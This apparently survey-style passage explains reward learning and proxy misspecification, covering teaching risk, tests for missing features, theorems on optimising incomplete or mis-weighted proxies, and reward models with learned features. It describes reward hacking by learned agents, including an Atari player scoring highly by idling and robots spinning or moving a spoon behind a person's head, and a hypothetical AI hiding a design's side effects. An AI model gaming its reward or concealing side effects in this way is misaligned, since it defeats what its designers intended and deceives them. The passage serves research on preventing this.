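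If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better model, that model may not contain the variables that the person's utility depends on. An extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks that some variables have counterparts. Trees, for example, form a recurring pattern that helps to predict things, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise it.

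One reply is that people can pick out a variable by describing it, because a capable AI will know what they mean. The usual answer is that knowing what people mean doesn't make an AI do what they want. An AI trained to get a person to press a button might understand exactly what the person wants from a fusion generator and still deliver a design whose side effects become apparent only after the person presses the button. But this answer assumes that the AI has found the right variable and addresses only the AI's motivation. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, likewise warns that readers of Wentworth's post confuse several related issues.

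The reply leaves open whether the person and the AI mean the same thing by the same word. The AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover everything needed for efficient fusion but omit the safety requirements that the person takes for granted. In that case, the AI's description lacks a feature, and neither side may notice.

Another reply accepts one side of the dilemma and has the AI use the person's beliefs along with their utility function. The person would judge the best plan to be the one that maximises expected utility under those beliefs. If they trust the AI's model, using their beliefs already means relying on that model, so nothing is lost. If they don't trust it, plans based on it would look reckless to them even if the AI had their utility function exactly right. But people's actual beliefs are often poor, so defenders of this reply appeal to the beliefs people would endorse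 on reflection, which are at least as hard to observe as values.

A more formal proposal defines the utility function in one loose model of the world and allows only hypotheses that come with a map back to that model. The utility function then has a value under every allowed hypothesis, but someone has to supply a model loose enough to fit whatever the world turns out to be.

### Measuring what the learner cannot see

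Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, calculated how much reward a learner can lose when its features differ from the teacher's. In their simple case, the true reward is w·φ(s), where w has length 1 and the teacher knows all k features. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that might drop some features or blend several into one.

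Some changes in the features make no difference to what the learner sees. These are the directions v for which Av = 0. The teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of w that falls on these invisible directions, or equivalently

ρ = max of w·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

When A only drops features, the teaching risk ρ is the square root of the sum of the dropped features' squared weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, a learner that lacks the second feature has a teaching risk of 0.6. The risk ranges from 0, when the learner sees everything that matters to the reward, to 1, when it sees none of it.

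Now let the learner imitate the teacher by matching feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Theorem 1 states that if the two policies' expectations are within ε of each other as the learner sees them, then their true returns differ by less than

ε/σ + ρD.

D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction perpendicular to the invisible ones. If A only drops features, σ is 1.

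The proof divides the difference between the two policies' expectations into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has length less than ε/σ, and since w has length 1, it changes the return by no more than that. The invisible part has length at most D, and each unit of it changes the return by at most ρ, so it adds a second term of at most ρD. When the learner sees all the features exactly, this term is zero and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee remains. Otherwise, the term stays the same however many demonstrations the learner gets, as does the loss from a nonlinear residual.

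Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. (Dividing these by about 1.58 would give w a length of 1 without changing any comparison.) Each cell has its own indicator feature. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. The learner sees only the middle cell's feature, whose true weight is zero, so w lies entirely in directions the learner cannot see and the teaching risk is 1.

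The best policy goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner that imitates the best policy perfectly in its own features may end up with the mirror image, which is the worst policy. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a less good policy, such as going to the middle and alternating between cells 3 and 4. With γ = 0.9 and the cell values listed, the returns are as follows.

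| Demonstration | Teacher's return | Return of the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 2.09 | −2.09 |

The bound is often pessimistic. In a grid with 100 features, the researchers gave learners random matrices A and measured how well they did. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but many learners with a fairly high risk also did well. This was more common when later rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones, because a learner that could recognise a single good place had time to go there. Teaching risk also doesn't account for how features occur together. If a missing feature always equals one that the learner has, the learner loses nothing by lacking it, although ρ may be large.

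Since demonstrations alone can't remove the risk, Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features to the learner's list. A teacher who could add any feature would add w·φ itself, which amounts to telling the learner the reward, so they restricted the teacher to a fixed set. Their algorithm adds whichever available feature lowers ρ most, and then the learner imitates the teacher again. With 70 random features to choose from, the algorithm did significantly better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature, but that method was much slower and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

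To calculate ρ, however, the teacher must know the true weights and exactly what the learner sees, and a designer who has overlooked a feature knows neither.

### Noticing that no available reward fits

Behaviour can reveal that the learner is missing a feature. In the row of five cells, the best policy crosses the middle cell when it starts on the left, then avoids it. A learner that sees only the middle cell will judge this suboptimal whether it gives the cell a positive or a negative weight. Haug and colleagues prove more generally that any teaching risk above zero makes the truly best policy look suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except a reward of zero everywhere. Their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment this set has corners, so a small risk can go unnoticed.

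Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this clue into a test. Their robot uses the maximum-entropy model with a rationality parameter β, so the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(−β θ·Φ(path)),

where Φ(path) lists the path's feature totals and θ gives the cost of each. A high β means that the person's behaviour is close to the best for those costs. Designers usually fix β in advance. Here the robot infers it along with θ, and if β comes out low for every θ, then no reward on its list explains the behaviour well. The researchers fixed the length of θ at 1, since only the product of β and θ affects the probabilities.

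Twelve people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to infer the right weights with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the model, the robot spread probability over all the weights and assigned most of it to the lowest values of β.

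Two other cases went less well. In the first, the starting position was different, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently learned from these paths to avoid the laptop. In the second, people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature with the same name, but its designer measured closeness differently from the participants, by adding up the distance at every moment. The ideal path under this feature dropped to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like a poor one, although all twelve together were enough to identify the feature.

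For physical corrections the robot needs a faster test, since it has to respond while someone is pushing it. It compares the person's push u with the weakest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table. If someone pushes the arm straight down, hardly any weaker push would have lowered it as much, so β is high. If someone twists the arm to straighten the cup and happens to lower it a little, a much weaker push would have had the same effect on height, so β is low. The robot then scales its change in the weights by the probability that its features explain the push.

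With corrections from twelve more people, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). Bobu and colleagues then compared the method with a version that treated every push as evidence about the known features. Another twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method came significantly closer to the feature totals of the desired path (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method. But a robot that correctly ignores a push about the cup's angle still carries the cup at the wrong angle, and participants didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

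The test can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people make mistakes. For corrections, researchers must also calibrate it on pushes they have already labelled as explained or unexplained. The test becomes weaker as the set of possible rewards grows, because a flexible reward function can explain almost any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs to detect that no reward explains them all. Milli and colleagues' test for missing features has a similar weakness, since a robot with nearly all the right features always passes it. Errors are easier to detect when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features than when it is a neural network, because the weighted sum can explain fewer inputs.

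### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has noticed that something is missing, it could ask for full demonstrations and learn a new reward from raw sensor data. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had it ask about the missing feature instead. The person provides feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot then proceeds as follows:

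1. Train a neural network to give each state in a trace a higher value than the states after it, and to give all starting points similar values and all end points similar values.
2. Add the network's output to the list of features with a weight of zero.
3. Return to the correction that it couldn't explain, and use it to update the weight.

Traces provide a lot of data because every pair of states in a trace is a comparison. A trace of 31 states gives 465 comparisons, and ten such traces give 4,650.

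The researchers tested this on a robot arm that had two features and lacked a third, which was either closeness to the laptop, distance from the table or closeness to a person. The baseline was maximum-entropy IRL with a neural-network reward, which had the same known features and used demonstrations containing more states than the traces did. On 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward than the baseline's at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). It also improved with more traces, while the baseline did not consistently improve with more demonstrations.

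In all three tasks, the researchers defined the true reward as a weighted sum of the known features and the missing one. The experiment therefore shows that traces are a good way to teach a feature, but not that people's preferences are a weighted sum of the features once they have taught the missing one.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught the same three features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. Their features were less accurate than the experts' but much better than untrained networks. When the robot lacked only one feature, rewards built on these novice features still beat the baseline, even though the baseline learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The extended method beat the baseline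 on rewards that combined two or three features when experts taught the features, but not when the novices did, which suggests that errors in several learned features add up.

Participants in these studies taught features that the researchers had described to them. In ordinary use, a person would first have to work out which feature the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues point out that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to demonstrate, and that constraints with sharp boundaries would be awkward to teach as a gradual decline. The network also had trouble distinguishing relevant inputs from correlated ones, so the researchers trained it on either positions or orientations but not both.

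The method adds new features but doesn't correct existing ones, so it can't help if the robot's measure of distance from the table differs from what people mean by it. A new feature must also be a function of what the robot already records. Suppose a person minds the cup passing over the laptop only when the cup is full. The robot records only the positions of its joints and the objects, and the orientation of its hand, so no trace can teach it to tell whether the cup is full.

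Even with a sensor for this, a weighted sum of fullness and closeness to the laptop couldn't express the preference, just as no weighted sum of helpfulness and safety equals their product. Bobu and colleagues used a weighted sum to keep the number of weights small, and they note that their algorithm doesn't require one. A person who already knows that fullness and closeness interact could also teach the combination as a single feature, "risk of spilling on the laptop".

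## What happens when an incomplete list of values is optimised, 2009 to 2026

People can teach a robot a missing feature only if someone notices the gap in time. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that a powerful AI with a nearly complete list of human values could still produce a future with almost nothing of value in it. If the list left out only boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, the AI might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. If the list included every feeling that people enjoy but didn't require the feelings to be about something real, the AI might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky doesn't think that every omission would do this much damage, only that more than one would on its own.

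A commenter on the post replied that an agent can optimise one function relentlessly only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Even if we assume such an agent, the post gives examples but no model, so it does not explain what makes omitting a value harmful.

### A model with a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a robot that optimises an incomplete list of what a human values. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Attribute i can't fall below a minimum bᵢ. The human gives the robot a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the robot gradually changes the world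 to maximise the proxy.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one weren't, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process couldn't have settled. The argument holds for any continuous, increasing proxy, linear or not. It doesn't show that the human is worse off, since the gains in other attributes might outweigh the loss.

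Theorem 2 identifies when harm is certain. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the minimums bᵢ, is compact. This means that the set includes its own boundary, and that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

Compactness holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy that omits attributes and every omitted attribute k, optimising the proxy brings the human's utility down to u or lower whenever the minimum of k is low enough. Compactness leads to harm because, when that minimum is low enough, the robot can start from the state with the highest proxy value among those worth at least u, lower k further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The highest proxy values must therefore lie among states worth less than u.

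Compactness is likely when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). Compactness follows if three things hold:

- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and falls towards zero.
- The extra constraint used by a little more of any attribute stays above some fixed positive amount.

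Sensitivity can fall because people care less about each further unit or because each further unit costs more.

### A recommender system

In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, with equal weights. The system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows one path the system could take.

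| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best possible utility is 20, with every attribute at 5. The system continues past that state because the proxy is still rising, and it ends with lower utility than it started with. A designer who watched only the first half of the run would think the proxy was excellent.

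The harm from omitting attributes depends on how many are missing. A proxy with one attribute ends at a utility of 10, and an equally weighted proxy with three ends at 17.3, which is below the best but above the start. The minimum of zero also limits the harm, so the example doesn't show utility falling without limit. The example also doesn't quite fit Theorem 2, which assumes that C rises with each attribute everywhere, because the square of a negative number falls as the number rises.

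The philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example that does fit. Two attributes x and y satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, but the robot maximises a proxy, x alone. If y can't fall below zero, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If y can fall to −10, the robot gives up ten units of y to gain about 0.07 units of x, ending with x at about 4.32 and a utility of about −5.7. Since x can never exceed 4.33, lowering the minimum of y further can make utility arbitrarily low.

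### When utility and constraint are both linear

In both examples utility is a plain sum, so a linear reward doesn't prevent the harm. The curvature is in the constraint. Now remove that too. Let utility be Σ wᵢsᵢ and let the constraint be Σ cᵢsᵢ ≤ K, with all the weights w and costs c positive. If the robot moves M units of the constraint from attribute k to attribute j, then s_k falls by M/c_k and s_j rises by M/c_j, so utility changes by

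M(w_j/c_j − w_k/c_k).

The sign of this change doesn't depend on M, so a transfer that helps at first never begins to hurt. If the proxy consists of the attribute with the highest w/c, moving everything into it never lowers utility.

Neth gives an example with the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and utility x + 2y. Suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 3, where the utility is 8. The table shows the utility the robot reaches with each proxy.

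| Proxy | Omitted attribute can't fall below 0 | Omitted attribute can fall to −100 |
|---|---|---|
| y | 10 | 110 |
| x | 5 | −95 |

Each proxy omits one attribute and drives it to its minimum. Optimising the first proxy reaches the best possible state, while optimising the second spends the budget in the worst possible way. Compactness fails here, as it does whenever the utility and constraint functions are both linear. For any two attributes, one can be traded for the other in at least one direction without changing the constraint total or lowering utility, and the trade can continue forever.

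Optimising an incomplete proxy drives everything the proxy omits to its minimum, whether or not returns diminish. If returns do diminish and the minimums are low enough, every incomplete proxy is guaranteed to cause harm. Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy can be harmless or ruinous, depending on whether it omits something worth more per unit of resources than what replaced it.

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, attributes more of the problem to curvature. ("Goodharting" means optimising a measure until it stops tracking what it was meant to measure.) Armstrong argues that people fear extreme outcomes because they know their preferences aren't linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. If preferences were linear and some other conditions held, there would be nothing to fear. One of those conditions is that the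 true reward is among the candidates the AI considers, which Armstrong thinks is the hardest to ensure. The proxy x in the table doesn't meet this condition. Linear preferences make it possible to omit something safely, but the designer still has to know what can be left out.

### Two remedies and their assumptions

For their remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the compactness condition and also assume that U and C are smooth. They further assume that U is concave and C is convex, which rules out increasing returns.

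One remedy is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is U with those attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. The recommender would stop at 19.5, in the second row of its table. But the robot then has to avoid changing a long list of things that nobody has described to it.

The other remedy is for the human to replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could instantly destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. If the human has to allow for such a robot, the best policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes resources from attributes outside the proxy only to raise the proxy. The human builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest current sensitivities,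 which must be strictly higher than those of the rest. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any increase in this proxy then increases utility. The robot must also change the world slowly enough to stay inside that neighbourhood until the next update, and it must not obstruct the update.

In the recommender, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was initially the right one. Once all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the human should stop optimising that proxy. The failure came from continuing past this point.

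Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the human always lists the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all others constant, the process converges to the best possible state.

Neth replies that the human would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one currently matters, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests instead stopping whenever things start getting worse, which requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. That can still be hard to know, since harm may appear late or have some other cause. In the recommender, stopping at the first decline would have given the full 20.

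### Neth's objections to the theorem

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the harm also requires a low enough minimum. In the example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and a minimum of zero, compactness holds, but optimising the incomplete proxy from (2, 2) raises the world's value from 4 to about 4.25.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a floor. If no state is worth less than some amount, then the states worth at least that amount are all the states with C(s) ≤ 0. These extend downwards forever, so the set is not compact. For example, squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve breaks compactness, even though the ranking of states and the robot's behaviour stay the same.

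Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The condition depends only on how people rank states, and it doesn't require curvature. In the linear example that starts at (2, 3), it holds for the proxy x, because any state with y = 0 is worth at most 5. It fails for the proxy y, and optimising y does no harm.

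Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommender example, a state with no diversity can still be worth 17.3, more than the starting 16, and so can a state with no well-being. The condition therefore fails for both omitted attributes, but optimising the proxy still does harm because it drives both to zero at once.

Another objection is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave attributes out. Neth points out that a proxy can also include every attribute and combine them wrongly, as when someone who doesn't know the right weights uses x + y in place of αx + βy. If the recommender's proxy gives revenue and engagement a weight of 1, and diversity and well-being a weight of 0.1, the system ends at a utility of about 15.5, still below where it started, even though the proxy includes every attribute.

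### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In its attributes framework, human value is a continuous function U of n attributes and rises strictly with each one. A tradeoff proxy is any other continuous function of the same attributes that also rises strictly with each one. An agent that optimises such a proxy therefore cares about everything people care about, in the right direction, and can be wrong only about how much the attributes are worth relative to each other.

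They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it brings expected human value to η or below in the limit, whatever the starting distribution over states and the method of optimisation. η can be any number from the lowest possible human value up to, but not including, the highest. They prove in Theorem 6.1 that if the set of possible attribute combinations is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a human value of η or less. The frontier consists of the points, including limits of possible points, from which no attribute can rise without another falling.

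An increasing proxy always has its highest value somewhere on the frontier, so if every frontier point is worth more than η, maximising such a proxy can't bring the value down to η. To prove the converse, Cross and colleagues take a bad frontier point and construct a surface that touches the set of possible combinations only there. They then build an increasing function with this surface as a level surface, so that its highest value among the possible combinations is at the bad point.

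In the recommender, the frontier consists of the states whose squares total exactly 100. The worst of these puts everything into one attribute and has a utility of 10. Some tradeoff proxies therefore reduce utility to 10, but none can reduce it further. A utility of 10 is worse than the 14.1 that resulted from the designers' original proxy, which omitted two attributes. Including all four attributes in the proxy does protect the designers from the state where every attribute is zero, because that state is not on the frontier.

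Optimising a proxy can lead to the lowest possible human value only if the set of possibilities is unusual. For a given set, some human value function and some tradeoff proxy produce this outcome exactly when the set, or its boundary, contains a point that can't be compared with any other, meaning that every other point is higher on some attribute and lower on another. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a tilted rhombus, and describe such sets as possible but not very natural.

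All of this can happen when utility and the proxy are both linear. When x + y ≤ 5, x and y have minimums of zero, and utility is x + 2y, maximising the proxy 2x + y leads to (5, 0), the point on the frontier with the lowest utility, even though the proxy includes both attributes.

### From possible proxies to likely ones

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every proxy that omits an attribute, while Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one proxy that includes every attribute is harmful. Their result could not extend to every tradeoff proxy, because the human's own utility function counts as one and optimising it does no harm. They say explicitly that they do not prove how likely a harmful proxy is.

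The gap is even wider in another of their results. In it, states are points in a box, and training keeps the agent's values within a chosen tolerance of the human's, except with a chosen small probability. However small the tolerance and probability are, some fully catastrophic proxy meets this condition. The proof uses a proxy that nearly matches the human's value function but has a thin spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues concede that such a function is not particularly natural. The theorem gives no reason to think training would produce one, but a test based on average agreement could not rule it out.

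We need a probability distribution over proxies to estimate how likely harm is. Suppose the recommender's four weights are the absolute values of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average final utility is then about 17.0, and about 74% of the proxies end above the starting value of 16. Typical errors in the weights therefore have fairly mild effects in this example, although the worst tradeoff proxy ends at 10. If the system had started at 19, the same distribution would have produced a loss on average. Cross and colleagues suggest a distribution that favours simple functions, but note that the answer would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

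The starting point also matters when deciding what counts as catastrophic. The best utility in the recommender is 20, so a proxy that ends at 19.9 counts as 19.9-catastrophic, even though it leaves everyone better off than before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing the outcome with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Anything worse is harmful. They measure the harm using a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection to human preferences. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first level towards the second, undoing what people have built up.

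*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same researchers, averages over proxies instead of looking for the worst one. It treats the true reward, the proxy and the environment as random, and assumes an agent that knows its environment and optimises the proxy perfectly. The model doesn't use a list of features, so it covers both linear and nonlinear rewards. Under the paper's conditions, such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large number of bits of information about the true reward. A designer who specifies the proxy through comparisons or written rules has to provide at least that many bits.

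This result is closer than an existence proof to what Yudkowsky claimed, but it also assumes part of his claim. In the scenarios Marklund and colleagues consider, a capable agent with an unrelated goal almost always brings the true reward close to zero, while an agent that acts at random leaves the world roughly as it was. They acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed reward have been benign. In their model the danger comes from competence, and they prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The recommender behaves similarly, since a weaker optimiser that reached only the third row of its table would have delivered the best possible result.

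## Reward models with learned features and a linear last layer, 2017 to 2026

For language models, the proxy reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's judgments to score answers. The approach dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and others used deep networks to learn rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Reward models still compute a weighted sum of features, but the network learns these features during training, and nobody specifies in advance what they measure.

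### From text to a score

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and its last layer uses the final list to predict the next word. To build a reward model, engineers replace that last layer with a single weighted sum. For a prompt x and an answer a, the rest of the network produces a vector φ(x, a), often of several thousand numbers, and the score is

r(x, a) = w·φ(x, a).

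People find it easier to compare two answers than to give each one a number, so training normally uses comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer a to b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

If a scores 1 more than b, the predicted probability P that people choose a is 73%, and if it scores 3 more, P is 95%. When people choose a, training moves the last layer's weights in the direction (1 − P)(φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)), so a choice that was already likely changes them little. The same error signal usually passes back through the rest of the network and changes φ too.

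Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for departing from the model it started as. If π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) exp(w·φ(x, a)/β).

This is Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy distribution, except that answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. Best-of-N selection, an alternative that takes less compute, draws N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

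As long as training can change the features φ, a linear last layer hardly restricts the reward. For example, suppose helpfulness h and safety s are each 0 or 1. No weighted sum of h and s equals their product, but a hidden unit can compute the product as max(0, h + s − 1), and the last layer can put all its weight on that unit. If engineers freeze the network before it has such a unit, the last layer may be unable to represent the product, so linearity and completeness are again substantive assumptions.

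### Freezing the features

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, froze learned features in order to measure how uncertain the weights are. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learned to play Atari video games from twelve ranked recordings of mediocre play, without seeing the score. It works as follows:

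1. Train a network to rank the recordings. Also train it to predict the next screen, the action between two screens and the number of steps between them, and to reconstruct each screen.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer. The 64 numbers that feed into that layer are the features.
3. Add up the features over each recording τ to get a total Φ(τ).
4. Start from some list of weights w of length 1 and repeatedly propose a small random change. Keep a change that makes the 66 pairwise rankings more probable, and sometimes keep one that makes them less probable.

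In the long run, the fourth step visits each region of weights in proportion to its probability given the rankings. This is fast because the reward is linear. A recording's total reward is w·Φ(τ), so the network processes each recording only once. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. For these games, that meant more than ten hours of training per sample on a powerful graphics processor.

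The first step includes extra prediction tasks because features learned from only a few rankings can fit those rankings but miss something relevant to the real score. Training on the rankings and these tasks together worked better than training on either alone.

The table shows average scores for a player trained on the mean of the sampled rewards. T-REX is an earlier method that fits a single reward network to the same rankings, and GAIL is Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method.

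| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 747.3 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three of them. Averaging over the uncertainty mattered in Enduro, where a player trained on the single most probable reward scored only 135.

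The samples also give a confidence bound on any policy's return. One estimate of the policy's feature expectations is enough to calculate its return under every sampled list of weights. The policy's true return should exceed the fifth percentile of these returns with 95% probability.

Brown and colleagues used this bound to check for reward hacking, which means earning a high learned reward without doing the task. In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. It scored zero, but its predicted return averaged 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four players trained on the real score. The fifth percentile of its predicted return, however, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained player. The sampled rewards differed slightly in the value they gave to waiting, some positive and some negative, and these differences added up over almost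 100,000 steps.

The check worked less well in Breakout. A player that never released the ball scored zero and had a bound of 1.0, while one that scored 401 had a bound of −370.2. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about good play. After the researchers added one ranked recording of each player, the bounds became −13.5 for the first and 289.1 for the second, which is the right order. A policy can therefore have a low bound because it is unfamiliar, even if it plays well.

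These bounds account for uncertainty about the weights but not about the features, so a bound can be narrow and wrong when a feature is missing. Brown and colleagues list well-trained features among the assumptions behind their bounds, and leave detecting missing features to future work.

### High test accuracy, wrong behaviour

A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still have learned the wrong reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They trained each network on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known reward, and made sure the network's inputs included everything that reward depends on.

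| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures, because in each task the worse robot scored higher under the learned reward. In feeding, the worse robot scored 277 and the better one 124.

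The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the network learned a small positive effect of speed on reward. By spinning, the robot reached speeds far outside that data, at which this small effect produced a large reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the robot's performance.

In the feeding task, the network learned the wrong function of a relevant input. The true reward depends on the spoon's distance from the mouth, which is the absolute value of a difference in position. In most examples the spoon approached from the front, where the signed difference and the distance rise and fall together, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference. As a result, it gave a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them. The network could have represented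 the absolute value, but few examples distinguished it from the signed difference.

Reward learning also failed when the reward model lacked a relevant input. In one version of the feeding task, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the reward model, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded in 99.0% of attempts. The reward model therefore needed information about the food that the robot could do without.

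The scratching task is the best evidence that known features still help. The robot still could not scratch after the researchers collected more comparisons, enlarged the network and removed irrelevant inputs. Performance improved drastically when they added a hand-made input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. The existing inputs already contained the information needed to compute this feature, but the network had not learned to compute it.

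These were small networks learning from physical measurements, and a large pretrained model may start with much better features. Newer tests on pretrained models still find a gap between predicting comparisons and choosing good outputs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear layer on the frozen features of a vision-language model makes a strong reward model, but that higher accuracy on comparisons need not improve best-of-N selection. Retraining the reward model on checked outputs from the captioning model it had to judge improved its choice of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

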